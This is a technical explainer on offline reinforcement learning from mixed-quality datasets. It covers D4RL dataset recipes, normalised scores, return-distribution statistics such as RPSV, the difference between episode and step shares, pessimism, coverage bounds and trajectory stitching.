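# Trajectory returns in offline reinforcement learning datasets: what they reveal about learning a good policy from mixed-quality data

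## Offline reinforcement learning and where mixed-quality data come from

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act only from a fixed set of recorded experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The offline version suits fields such as robotics, driving and health care, where experiments are expensive or dangerous and logs already exist. These logs usually vary in quality because some come from skilled operators and finished controllers and others from beginners and half-trained programs, and often nobody has recorded which are which.

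### States, actions and returns

In a simple example, a robot moves through a small grid of squares with a start, an exit and a few patches of lava. Its state is the square it is on, and its actions are the four possible moves. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the exit adds 10, and stepping into lava subtracts 10 and ends the run. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

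A trajectory, or episode, is one recorded run from a starting state to an end, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. If the shortest route takes seven moves, a run along it has a return of 3. A run that takes seventeen moves to reach the exit has a return of −7, and one that hits lava on the third move has a return of −13. Learning algorithms usually discount later rewards slightly by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is, for example, 0.99. Published scores are normally the undiscounted sum.

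The most widely used tasks have the same structure on a larger scale. Hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d are three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The state describes the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, and an action sets the force at each joint. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal as running as fast as possible without falling, for at most 1,000 steps.

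*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the field's standard benchmark, defines the offline problem as learning from a fixed dataset of transitions without access to the environment. Each transition records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner cannot try an action that is missing from the data or collect more runs around a promising state. In the strict case, it cannot test candidate policies either. Fu and colleagues criticised earlier work for tuning its settings by running policies in the simulator, which a hospital or a factory could not do.

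The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. It is usually unknown and may be a mixture of many policies. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal et al., 2023) allows for this by writing a dataset as N trajectories, each with its own behaviour policy. When those policies differ clearly in performance, the dataset is mixed-quality.

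### Value estimates for actions nobody took

Many offline methods depend on a value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. On the grid, the second square of the shortest route is six moves from the exit. Moving right from there has a value of 4 if the policy then stays on the route, because each of the six moves earns −1 and the exit earns 10.

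A neural network can learn such values from recorded transitions. For a transition from state s to state s′ with reward r, training pushes Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the policy being learned would currently choose in s′. Training alternates between this step and one that shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q. The dataset contains s′ but may not contain an example of a′ being taken in that state.

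Suppose every recorded run moved right from that second square, and that moving up leads into lava. Moving up is worth −11, but no transition in the dataset contains that move, so training doesn't determine the network's estimate of its value, which might be −20 or 6. If it is −20, the policy avoids the move and the error does little harm. If it is 6, the policy chooses moving up over moving right. The target for the first square then becomes −1 + 6 = 5 (ignoring the discount) instead of the correct 3, and the error spreads back along the route. Because the policy always shifts towards the highest estimate, it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. A robot learning online would step into the lava once and correct the estimate at the next update, but an offline learner never gets that correction because it can't try the move.

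Researchers call such actions out-of-distribution because they lie outside the support, the set of state-action pairs that the behaviour policy takes with non-zero probability. Early benchmark results showed how much these actions can harm learning. In 2020 Fu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong online algorithm, on fixed data without constraining which actions it could choose. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, SAC scored −4.3 on halfcheetah data from a half-trained agent and 0.8 on the matching hopper data. Behavioural cloning (BC), which copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, scored 36.1 and 29.0 on the same two datasets.

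Another result in that table supports the explanation. Unrestrained SAC scored 30.5 on halfcheetah data from a random policy, far better than on the data from the more capable agent, so quality can't be all that matters. A random policy tries a wide range of actions in the states it reaches, so the data leave fewer value estimates unchecked. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) reported the same pattern on a grid task, where an ordinary value-learning algorithm failed on expert data and did well on fully random data.

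Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, still call drift away from the recorded data the field's primary challenge. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, a new library of shared datasets, tested six offline algorithms and reported each one's best checkpoint, because several value-based methods can diverge late in training on narrow data. Even at its best checkpoint, TD3+BC scored 2.8 on expert recordings of a simulated hand opening a door, compared with 104.3 for BC. The researchers had not tuned the algorithms for the new datasets, so poor settings may account for part of that gap.

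For this reason offline methods stay near the data. Some penalise the policy for departing from recorded actions, some lower the estimated values of unrecorded ones, and others copy the data with extra weight on the actions that look best. Lin, Zhang and colleagues present their 2026 method as free of pessimism, and it deliberately explores beyond the dataset in learned simulators, but even this method keeps a term that discourages out-of-distribution actions. A policy that must stay close to the behaviour policy also stays close to its faults, a drawback that Hong and colleagues call anchoring. How much this harms the learned policy depends on who or what produced the data.

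### Where mixed-quality data come from

The most common source of mixed-quality data in research is the replay buffer. An online agent such as SAC stores its transitions in a buffer while it trains, and learns from samples of them. The saved buffer is a record of the agent's progress, from its first attempts to its latest and usually best ones. Poor trajectories can far outnumber good ones in such a record. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) reports that the hopper buffer in the standard benchmark holds 2,041 trajectories, with an average return of about 467 and a maximum of 3,193. Its 402,000 steps average fewer than 200 per trajectory, against a limit of 1,000, so the typical run ended in an early fall.

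Merging datasets is a second source of mixed-quality data. A team may pool logs from an old controller and its replacement to get more data. Fu and colleagues deliberately built such datasets, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy, because they expected methods that stay close to the behaviour policy to fail when the data include poor trajectories. Their 2020 results mostly confirmed this, since the algorithms did about as well as on the weaker half alone, except on hopper. Newer methods do much better. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes a method that scored between 109 and 117 on all three robots with data merged in this way.

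Human operators also produce mixed-quality data. When several people steer a robot by remote control, a practised operator finishes quickly, while a beginner fumbles or drops the object. The pooled recordings resemble a merged dataset, except that the proportions may be unknown. Standard benchmarks cover this case poorly. D4RL includes 25 human demonstrations for each of four tasks, in which a simulated hand hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball, but it does not sort them by operator skill. Having so few demonstrations also makes learning harder. In the 2026 tests by Younis and colleagues, no algorithm scored above 27.6 on the human datasets for the door, hammer and ball tasks, or on the partly synthetic "cloned" datasets that extend them.

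In some datasets, most attempts fail. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) includes an extreme case, collected by a random agent in a grid with lava, where 3.1% of the trajectories earned a positive return and the average return was 0.024. Hong and colleagues expect many realistic datasets to also contain mostly low-return trajectories and a few good ones, because good ones are harder to collect. Undirected behaviour can produce similar data without outright failure. In Lin, Wang and Zheng's currency-selling task, for example, the recorded policy holds its money four times out of five and otherwise sells a random share.

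### The D4RL recipes

Younis and colleagues describe D4RL as still the default offline benchmark in November 2026, and its names for the locomotion datasets are now widely used. Each name refers to a way of producing a dataset, which is the same for hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d. The original D4RL paper does not describe full-replay, which Lin, Wang and Zheng list alongside the other five dataset types.

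| Name | How the data arise | Quality of the trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| random | A randomly initialised policy acts | Poor throughout |
| medium | A SAC agent acts after its training stopped early | Middling |
| medium-replay | The replay buffer of an agent, up to the point where it reaches the medium level | From helpless to middling |
| full-replay | The complete replay buffer of a SAC agent | From helpless to expert |
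| medium-expert | Equal parts of medium and expert data | Two distinct levels |
| expert | A fully trained SAC agent acts | High |

The medium-replay, full-replay and medium-expert dataset types contain mixed-quality data. The other three types each come from a single policy, although that policy still does better on some runs than on others.

Dataset names such as "medium" are imprecise. Lin, Wang and Zheng put the medium agent at about a third of the expert's performance, while *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* puts it at about half. The hopper medium-replay dataset has also changed size, from 200,920 steps in the 2020 paper to about twice as many in the version counted in 2023. The same name can also mean something different in another collection. Minari has its own halfcheetah dataset called "medium", and BC trained on it scored 95.2, close to expert level. Comparing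 two papers therefore requires knowing the collection and version as well as the name.

### The normalised score

Raw returns mean little across tasks. A return of 3,000 is nearly expert level for hopper and about a quarter of expert level for halfcheetah. Fu and colleagues therefore rescale a policy's average return R with two reference values:

normalised score = 100 × (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

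Here R_random is the average return of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random, and R_expert is the average return of a reference expert. Some papers leave out the factor of 100, so the expert scores 1. For the three locomotion robots, the expert is a SAC agent trained online, and the reference values are as follows.

| Task | Random | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| hopper | −20.27 | 3,234.3 |
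| halfcheetah | −280.18 | 12,135.0 |
| walker2d | 1.63 | 4,592.3 |

By convention, a score of 100 matches the return of a reference expert, and a better policy scores above 100. The reference differs between domains. For the simple maze tasks, it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data, and for some others, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. Minari's locomotion datasets use stronger experts, with 1.34 times the return of D4RL's on halfcheetah and 1.49 times on walker2d. A halfcheetah policy that scores 100 by D4RL's references would score about 75 by Minari's.

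The same formula gives the average trajectory in the 2023 count of hopper medium-replay a score of 15 and the best just under 99. The scores of published policies trained under this recipe fall throughout that range and beyond it. In 2020, on the smaller version of the dataset, BC scored 11.8, and BEAR, a value-based method that keeps the policy close to the data, scored 33.7. The 2026 method of Lin, Wang and Zheng scored 110.7, a return of roughly 3,580, higher than any trajectory in the 2023 count.

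Someone with a new mixed-quality dataset usually has no such published scores to consult. They must judge from the trajectories and their returns whether a learned policy is likely to achieve a return near the dataset's average, near that of its best trajectory, or higher than both.

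## How to compute and read the return distribution

Computing the return distribution takes a few lines of code and no training, so it is a sensible first measurement on any new dataset. Most mistakes come from misjudging where a trajectory begins and ends, or from confusing a share of the episodes with a share of the time steps. On one widely used kind of hopper data, confusing the two shares gives 50% instead of 2%.

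### Summing the rewards

Datasets often store transitions in one long table, so computing returns starts with splitting the table into trajectories. TensorFlow's catalogue of the D4RL hopper datasets describes a format with separate flags for the last step of a trajectory and for a terminal step. The terminal flag marks a step where the task itself ended, for example because the robot fell. If the last step lacks that flag, the recording stopped while the robot was still going, usually at the time limit.

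A script that splits the dataset only at terminal steps joins each trajectory that reached the step limit to the next one and sums their rewards. In hopper, the best trajectories are the ones that reach the limit, so this bug produces a false tail of very high returns. Checking that no trajectory is longer than the limit will catch it.

The script then adds up the rewards in each trajectory without discounting them, because discounting would change the shape of the distribution. If every step earns 1, runs of 200 and 1,000 steps have plain sums of 200 and 1,000, but with γ = 0.99 their discounted returns are about 87 and 100. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines its statistics on discounted returns, while the trajectory-weighting paper by Hong and colleagues uses plain sums. Plain sums are the better default because published scores use them.

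### Truncated runs and fragments

A time limit does no harm if every run had the same limit and the evaluation uses it too. A hopper score measures exactly the sum of rewards over at most 1,000 steps. That sum is less suitable for algorithms that need the return from a run with no time limit. *SMAC* (2026), which studies the move from offline to online training, treats hopper medium-replay and walker2d medium-replay as lacking full returns, because these tasks have no natural end and any recording cuts them off. On those two datasets, its experiments use the value-based method CQL instead of Cal-QL, a variant that relies on observed returns.

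Some runs are cut short for an outside reason, such as a logger crash or a file that ends in the middle of the final run. The recorded sum of rewards is then guaranteed to be a lower bound on the return of the complete run only if rewards are never negative. Dropping one such run from 2,000 barely changes the distribution, but in a set of 25 human demonstrations it is better to keep it and mark it on the plot.

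Fragments that start in the middle of a task are the hardest case. An expert hopper earns roughly 3.3 per step, so the rewards in a thirty-step fragment of one of its runs sum to about 100, a normalised score below 4, even though the robot is hopping well. Hong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which needs complete trajectories from ordinary starting states to compute the returns it uses to rank the data. They suggest estimating the missing part with a learned value function, but this brings back the risk of wrong value estimates. It is worth first checking whether timestamps allow the fragments to be rejoined. If they don't, reward per step gives a rough comparison between fragments of similar length that start in similar states.

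### Scaling and plotting

Normalised returns can be compared across datasets if the reference values stay fixed. For a new task with no published references, two agreed values in raw units can serve instead, such as the typical return of a failed run and that of the best operator. Hong, Kumar and colleagues instead plot returns rescaled so that the worst trajectory in each dataset scores 0 and the best scores 1. This shows the shape of the distribution clearly but hides how good the returns are, since the best run scores 1 whether it came from an expert or a beginner. A single extreme return can also shift the other scores.

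The first histogram should count episodes, with a logarithmic vertical axis. On a linear axis, if 45,000 poor runs fall into one bar 10 centimetres tall, a bar for 10 good runs would be about 0.02 millimetres tall, too short to see. The second histogram should weight each trajectory by its length, so that the bars count time steps.

The number of episodes and steps should appear beside the plots, along with the mean, median, top decile (the return that only a tenth of the trajectories exceed), maximum and RPSV. The mean is also the basis of trajectory quality (TQ). State-action coverage (SACo) measures the range of recorded behaviour, which none of these figures describes. The dataset's version also matters because the number of episodes can differ between versions. TensorFlow lists 8,793 episodes in version 0 of the hopper random data and 45,240 in version 2.

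### Return positive-sided variance

Hong and colleagues introduced the return positive-sided variance (RPSV) in 2023 to measure how far a dataset's better trajectories rise above its average:

RPSV = E[max(G − mean, 0)²]

Here G is the return of a trajectory drawn at random, with every trajectory equally likely. RPSV is the average, over all trajectories, of the squared amount by which each return exceeds the mean, with returns below the mean counted as zero. For example, three runs on the lava grid might have returns of 3, −7 and −13. Their mean is −5.67. Only the first return exceeds it, by 8.67, so RPSV is 8.67² / 3, or about 25. The ordinary variance, which also includes deviations below the mean, is about 44.

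A two-value case makes the behaviour of RPSV easier to see. Suppose that a share p of the trajectories return 1 and the rest return 0, as if an expert always succeeded and a novice always failed. The mean is p. Each good trajectory exceeds it by 1 − p and the others contribute nothing, which gives

RPSV = p(1 − p)²

The derivative is (1 − p)(1 − 3p), so RPSV peaks at p = 1/3, where it is 4/27, or about 0.148. The ordinary variance, p(1 − p), peaks at p = 1/2.

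| Share of good trajectories (p) | Mean | Variance | RPSV | Maximum minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.0810 | 0.90 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.2222 | 0.1481 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.1250 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0090 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The rows for 0.10 and 0.90 have the same variance, but RPSV is nine times as large for 0.10. In that dataset a few runs are far better than the rest, whereas the 0.90 dataset has a few that are far worse, which are of little use for finding better behaviour to copy.

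The value 4/27 (about 0.148) is also the maximum for any dataset whose returns lie between 0 and 1. The function being averaged is convex, so moving returns outwards to 0 or 1 while holding the mean fixed cannot lower the average. The maximum therefore occurs when every return is 0 or 1. A higher value means that some returns fall outside this range. In 2023 Hong and colleagues listed 0.151 for a half-expert dataset from ant, a four-legged robot. The ant expert scores above 1, since BC trained on its data alone reached 1.25.

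Datasets with the same mean can have very different RPSVs. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (Su, Luo and Zhang, 2025) compares the data that hopper agents generated during training with D4RL's hopper medium dataset. On a scale where 100 is the return of a trained SAC agent, the training data had a mean of 49.6 and an RPSV of 1,353, and the medium dataset had a mean of 50.6 and an RPSV of 92. Returns in the training data spread much further above their mean than those in the medium dataset, which cluster around theirs.

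That spread did not lead to a better policy. Cal-QL scored 54.2 on the training data and 103.0 on the medium data. Su and colleagues think Cal-QL was too pessimistic to use the high-return runs, but they did not test this explanation, and the datasets may differ in other ways. RPSV measures how much better some of the recorded runs are than the average, but a learner may still fail to benefit from them.

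RPSV is in squared units, so dividing by 10,000 converts it from a 0–100 scale to a 0–1 scale. Su and colleagues' figure of 92 for hopper medium becomes 0.0092, while Hong and colleagues reported 0.0066 for the same dataset in 2023. The two papers use different reference agents. Su and colleagues chose one weaker than D4RL's expert, whose data average 125.7 on their scale. Stretching all returns by 18% raises RPSV by 39%, which is enough to account for the difference. All values below are on the 0–1 scale.

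### Typical shapes

A single narrow peak usually means that one consistent policy produced the data. In the 2023 figures from Hong and colleagues, the walker2d expert data have an RPSV of 0.00003. The random walker2d data have an even lower RPSV, 0.000001, so the position of the peak matters as much as its width. A single policy can also produce widely spread returns. The walker2d medium data come from one half-trained agent and have an RPSV of 0.0104, more than 300 times that of the expert data, presumably because the agent walks for a long time on some attempts and falls early on others.

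Two separate peaks in the return distribution suggest a merged dataset. Hong, Kumar and colleagues found roughly this shape in 2023 when they combined complete runs from a weak and a strong policy. A single policy can also produce two peaks if the task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure. Comparing the first few steps of high-return and low-return runs helps to tell these cases apart, because two different policies should act differently from the start, while the good and bad runs of one policy should look alike until something goes wrong.

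Replay buffers tend to produce a broad and often lopsided spread of returns. In hopper medium-replay, for example, the average trajectory scores far below the best. If the file preserves the order of collection, plotting return against that order should show a rising trend. A broad spread with no trend might instead come from many operators of differing skill.

The fourth common shape is a mass of low returns with a thin upper tail. It is expected when most attempts at a task fail, but the way the data were cut can also produce it. In 2023, Hong, Kumar and colleagues took their merged datasets and kept only a segment of 10 to 50 steps from each trajectory. The policies were the same, but the distribution now had a long upper tail instead of two peaks. They attribute the tail to the varied starting states, some of which lead easily to high returns. The segments also differ up to fivefold in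 length, which spreads the returns even if the reward per step is constant. It is therefore worth plotting return against length and against starting state before attributing the top runs to a better policy.

### Counting episodes and counting steps

In hopper, a fall ends the episode. TensorFlow lists 45,240 episodes in the current random dataset and 1,028 in the expert one, each with about a million steps in total. The average random episode therefore lasts about 22 steps, and the average expert episode about 973, close to the limit of 1,000. Mixing the two datasets equally by episode therefore gives a very different dataset from mixing them equally by step.

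In 2023, Hong and colleagues built such mixtures from 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% expert data and the rest random, but did not say what the percentages counted. Hong, Kumar and colleagues describe the same method as combining percentages of trajectories. The published RPSVs can be used to check this. If every random trajectory scores 0 and every expert trajectory scores 1, RPSV is p(1 − p)², where p is the expert share of the trajectories.

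| Label | Expert episodes, if the label counts steps | RPSV, if it counts steps | RPSV, if it counts episodes | Published RPSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% expert | 10 of 44,798 (0.02%) | 0.00023 | 0.0098 | 0.00032 |
| 5% expert | 51 of 43,029 (0.12%) | 0.0012 | 0.0451 | 0.0014 |
| 10% expert | 103 of 40,819 (0.25%) | 0.0025 | 0.0810 | 0.0029 |
| 50% expert | 514 of 23,134 (2.2%) | 0.0212 | 0.1250 | 0.0247 |

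The three middle columns are calculated from the episode counts, and neither paper reports them. They leave little doubt that the percentages in the dataset names refer to steps. Estimates based on steps are within 30% of every published value, and are slightly low mainly because expert hopper runs score a little above 1. Estimates based on episodes are 5 to 31 times the published values. In the "50% expert" hopper data, therefore, only about 2% of the episodes are expert.

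In halfcheetah, no fall ends a run early, so every run lasts 1,000 steps and 1% of the steps is also 1% of the episodes. The published RPSV for its 1% expert mixture is 0.0082, close to the 0.0098 that the two-value formula gives and 26 times the figure for the hopper mixture with the same label. The two histograms also match for the expert and medium datasets in *Robotic manipulation datasets for offline compositional reinforcement learning*, because each contains 2,000 trajectories of exactly 500 steps.

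Hopper medium-expert is a milder case. The medium and expert policies each contribute half of its steps, but medium runs are shorter, averaging 457 steps, so expert runs make up only 32% of the 3,214 episodes. RPSV peaks at almost exactly this share, which helps explain why this dataset has the highest published RPSV for hopper, 0.0645. At this share, the formula gives 0.148 times the squared gap between the two return levels, so an RPSV of 0.0645 implies a gap of about 0.66.

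The step-weighted histogram describes the data a learner trains on when it samples transitions uniformly, as most do. In the half-expert hopper data, half of the training examples come from expert runs. The episode-weighted histogram describes how the behaviour policy performs on average and how the task starts, since each episode contributes one first step. In this dataset, 98% of the first actions are random, and a policy that copies them will usually fall before it reaches the states where expert examples are plentiful. In the 2023 tests by Hong and colleagues, BC trained on this dataset scored 0.04, close to the episode-weighted mean of about 0.02 and far from the step-weighted mean of about 0.5.

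A dataset description should give the total number of steps and episodes, and state whether any percentage refers to steps or episodes. *Expert*, Kallinteris's information page for Minari's newer hopper expert data, lists 999,164 steps and 1,086 episodes, so the average episode is about 920 steps long. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) defines its "70% suboptimal" data as 700,000 steps from early training and 300,000 from late training, which makes clear that the percentage refers to steps.

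### When good trajectories are very rare

The 2023 list by Hong and colleagues includes these values for hopper and walker2d:

| Dataset | Hopper RPSV | Walker2d RPSV |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.00003 | 0.000001 |
| random with 1% expert | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| expert | 0.0008 | 0.00003 |
| random with 10% expert | 0.0029 | 0.0026 |
| medium | 0.0066 | 0.0104 |
| medium-replay | 0.0188 | 0.0297 |
| random with 50% expert | 0.0247 | 0.0220 |
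| full-replay | 0.0418 | 0.0704 |
| medium-expert | 0.0645 | 0.0276 |

On its own, the hopper column understates how much room for improvement the mixture with 1% expert data offers. The mixture's average run falls over almost immediately and its best runs are expert ones, yet its RPSV is lower than that of the pure expert data. RPSV is so small here because it averages the squared excess over all the episodes, and only about 10 of the 44,798 have a non-negligible excess.

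RPSV can never be larger than the square of the gap between the maximum and mean returns, so a large RPSV guarantees a large gap. For hopper medium-expert, an RPSV of 0.0645 means that the best return exceeds the mean by at least 0.25. The gap can also be large when RPSV is small, so it has to be checked separately. In the 1% mixture, for example, RPSV is small but the gap is about 1, the full distance from a random policy to an expert.

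The 90th-percentile return also fails to reveal the expert episodes in the same situation. Even the half-expert hopper data has only 514 expert episodes, while the top tenth contains 2,313 episodes, so the 90th-percentile return still comes from a random run. In the 1% mixture, even the 99.9th-percentile return comes from a random run. When runs are short and numerous, a sorted list of the fifty highest returns is more informative than any percentile.

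That list also shows how much evidence supports the maximum. If the dataset has ten expert runs, losing one would lower RPSV by about a tenth and leave the maximum almost unchanged. If one run's return is far above all the others, the maximum depends on that run alone, and its return may be due to a lucky starting state or an error in the log. Someone should check the recording before using its return as a target.

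## Setting the target: the dataset average, the best trajectory, or better than both

A learned policy's target can mean at least four different levels of return. These levels can be far apart in a mixed-quality dataset, as in the half-expert hopper data, where only about 2% of episodes are expert.

| Reference level | How to find it | Half-expert hopper data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy's expected return | Average all trajectories | About 2 |
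| Mean of the top decile | Average the best tenth of the trajectories | About 22 |
| Best trajectory | Take the highest return | About 100 |
| Best policy the data support | Requires the states and actions as well as the returns | At least 100 |

These approximate scores follow from the episode counts if every random run scores 0 and every expert run scores 100.

The mean return of a dataset estimates the behaviour policy's expected return. Hong and colleagues bound the error of this estimate with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to differ from its expectation. For returns between 0 and 100, the 95% margin is about 27 points with 25 trajectories and 3 points with 2,041. A set of 25 human demonstrations therefore gives only a rough estimate of the operators' average performance.

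The top-decile mean is the average return of the runs that filtered BC would copy if it kept the best 10%. It may not match the performance of any real policy. In the hopper data, the top decile contains every expert run but is mostly random runs, and its mean of 22 is far from the average return of either policy.

The best policy the data support is the one with the highest expected return among all policies that keep to actions the dataset covers. It can combine behaviour from many trajectories, but it may still fall short of the optimal policy if the dataset lacks the right actions. For such cases, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) compares the learned policy with the best covered policy instead of the optimal one.

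### When the best trajectory is a lucky draw

The best trajectory's return can be too high or too low as an estimate of the best a learned policy can do. It is too high when luck contributed to the return. Hong and colleagues treat a trajectory's return as a single sample that depends on the starting state, chance events in the environment and the random choices of the policy that produced it. A learner can copy a fortunate action, but it can't control where it starts or chance events such as a helpful gust of wind.

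Suppose one policy's returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and all the variation comes from such outside events. The expected maximum is about 65 in a dataset of 10 runs and 82 in a dataset of 1,000, even though the policy is the same and copying it would earn 50 on average. The mean of the top 10% of runs depends less on the size of the dataset, but in the larger one it would still be nearly 18 points above the policy's average return.

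Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give an example with a single decision. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. If the dataset contains 999 tries of the best action and a single try of the other that happened to give 1, the worse action has the higher observed average. They prove that choosing the action with the highest observed average can fail in this way even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the data.

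Their remedy, known as pessimism, is to subtract from each action's estimated value a penalty that shrinks as the number of tries grows. With the confidence setting they recommend, the penalty is about 2.04 for the action with one try and 0.06 for the action with 999. The adjusted values are −1.04 and 0.44, so the learner correctly chooses the action with 999 tries.

Luck matters less in a deterministic environment where every run starts in the same state, because repeating the recorded actions reproduces the recorded return. In such an environment, the best policy supported by the data can achieve at least the return of the best trajectory, and may exceed it by stitching together parts of different trajectories.

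### Combining two trajectories

In a small example, two trajectories start in the same state, pass through the same middle state and then end. In trajectory A, the agent goes left twice and earns 1, then 0. In trajectory B, it goes right twice and earns 0, then 1. Both have a return of 1.

A value-based learner can work backwards from the end. At each step, called a backup, it sets an action's value to the reward plus the value of the best recorded action in the next state. The table lists the backups in order, without discounting.

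| State | Action | Recorded in | Reward | Value of the next state | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Left | A | 0 | 0 (end) | 0 |
| Middle | Right | B | 1 | 0 (end) | 1 |
| Start | Left | A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Start | Right | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle state, going right is the better action, so reaching that state is worth 1. Adding that 1 to the reward for the first action makes going left at the start worth 2 and going right worth 1. The policy therefore goes left, then right, and earns 2, although neither trajectory contains that sequence. Both actions appear in the data, so the policy doesn't depend on guesses about untried actions.

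BC learns to choose left or right with equal probability in both states. Its four possible runs earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, so its average return is 1, the same as the dataset's. Filtered BC can't separate the two trajectories because their returns are equal, and a return-conditioned policy has no example with a return of 2 to learn from.

Now suppose that trajectory B passes through its own middle state, with the same actions and rewards as before. Going left at the start still earns 1, but it leads to A's middle state, where the only recorded action earns 0. Both first actions now lead to a total return of 1, and no supported policy earns more. Going right in A's middle state might earn another 1, but no trajectory in the dataset does so.

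The two datasets have identical return histograms, with a mean of 1, a maximum of 1 and an RPSV of zero. But the best policy supported by the data earns 2 with one dataset and 1 with the other, so the histogram alone does not determine the highest achievable return. The difference can be much larger, as when ten trajectories pass through the same ten states and each earns 1 at a different step and nothing elsewhere. Every return is then 1, but a stitched policy earns 10. Before aiming above the best trajectory, it is worth checking whether runs that start well pass through states from which other runs finish well.

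### What the data must cover

Many offline algorithms are designed to return a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy. Hong and colleagues point out that this guarantee is loose when the behaviour policy is poor. On the half-expert hopper data, a policy that scores 2 would satisfy it.

A more useful guarantee compares the learned policy with a good policy that the data cover. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why the dataset need not contain that policy's complete trajectories. In their example, there is one state with two actions, and the behaviour policy chooses between them at random. Any given sequence of 20 actions appears in about one trajectory in a million. A method that reweights whole trajectories needs such sequences, so the data it requires can grow exponentially with their length. A value-based method only needs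 examples of each action in that state, and each action makes up half of the transitions.

The density ratio measures this kind of coverage. For a state-action pair, it is d(s, a) / μ(s, a), where d is the fraction of the target policy's steps spent on the pair and μ is the pair's fraction of the dataset. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio over all pairs. In the example with a shared middle state, each of the four recorded pairs makes up 1/4 of the dataset, and the stitched policy spends half its steps on each of two of them, so C is 2. With separate middle states, going left and then right requires a pair that isn't in the dataset, so C is infinite.

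Suppose that a share p of the transitions comes from a good policy, and let ν be the distribution of all the others. Then

μ(s, a) = p·d(s, a) + (1 − p)·ν(s, a) ≥ p·d(s, a)

because ν cannot be negative. Dividing gives d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ 1/p for every pair the good policy visits. The bound is the same whether the other transitions come from beginners, random actions or a broken controller. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) makes a similarly weak assumption, under which the behaviour policy must cover the states and actions of one optimal policy and can do anything elsewhere.

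Here p is the fraction of transitions, not episodes, that come from the expert, so for the expert policy C is at most about 2 in the half-expert hopper data and about 100 in the mixture with 1% expert data. These figures weight every step equally, but the definition used by Rashidinejad and colleagues discounts later steps. In a run of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the first step has about 1% of the discounted weight but only 0.1% of the transitions, which loosens the bound from 1/p to about 10/p.

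Rashidinejad and colleagues were among the first to connect this ratio to a performance guarantee for pessimistic learning, and they credit Jin and colleagues with a similar algorithm in 2020. Their proof assumes a finite number of states S, rewards between 0 and 1, and N transitions drawn independently from the data distribution. It also assumes that C is finite for an optimal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the learned policy's expected shortfall from the optimal policy is then at most about

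√(S·C / ((1 − γ)⁵·N))

If C = 1/p, then N/C equals pN, the number of transitions from the good policy. Adding a million poor transitions lowers p and raises N but leaves pN unchanged. By this measure, a low-return majority does not lower the target as long as the number of good transitions stays the same.

The formula is more useful for such comparisons than for predicting a score. With 100 states, γ = 0.99 and a million good transitions, it allows a shortfall of about 1,000, while the largest possible discounted return is 100. It also applies only when values are stored in a table, with one entry for each state and action. Jiang and Xie describe how, with function approximators such as neural networks, repeated backups can diverge even when data is unlimited and the model can represent the correct values. To rule this out, theorists usually assume that the model can also represent the result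 of every backup, and a larger model may violate that assumption more than a smaller one.

### Methods that construct stitched trajectories

In continuous tasks, two trajectories almost never visit exactly the same state, so the meeting point has to be approximate. Ordinary value-based methods rely on the neural network to give similar states similar values. Jiang and Xie give this some theoretical support for linear value functions, where the data only need to cover the combinations of features that matter for the target policy, even if its exact states never appear. Other methods explicitly build the connections between trajectories.

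In *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications*, Hepburn and Montana (2022) go through each recorded trajectory and search the dataset for a better next state at every step. This state must have a higher estimated value than the original next state and be more likely under learned models of the robot's movement. Another model generates an action to connect the current state to the new one. The new trajectory replaces the old one only if its predicted return is higher by a set margin. They run this procedure five times.

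In the 2022 experiments, stitching raised BC's score from 29.6 to 50.2 on hopper medium-replay and from 34.7 to 61.5 on walker2d medium-replay. The hopper scores varied widely between training runs. On expert data, which left little room for improvement, stitching changed the scores by less than one point. Building trajectories explicitly did not always give the best result, since CQL had a published score of 95.0 on hopper medium-replay without doing so.

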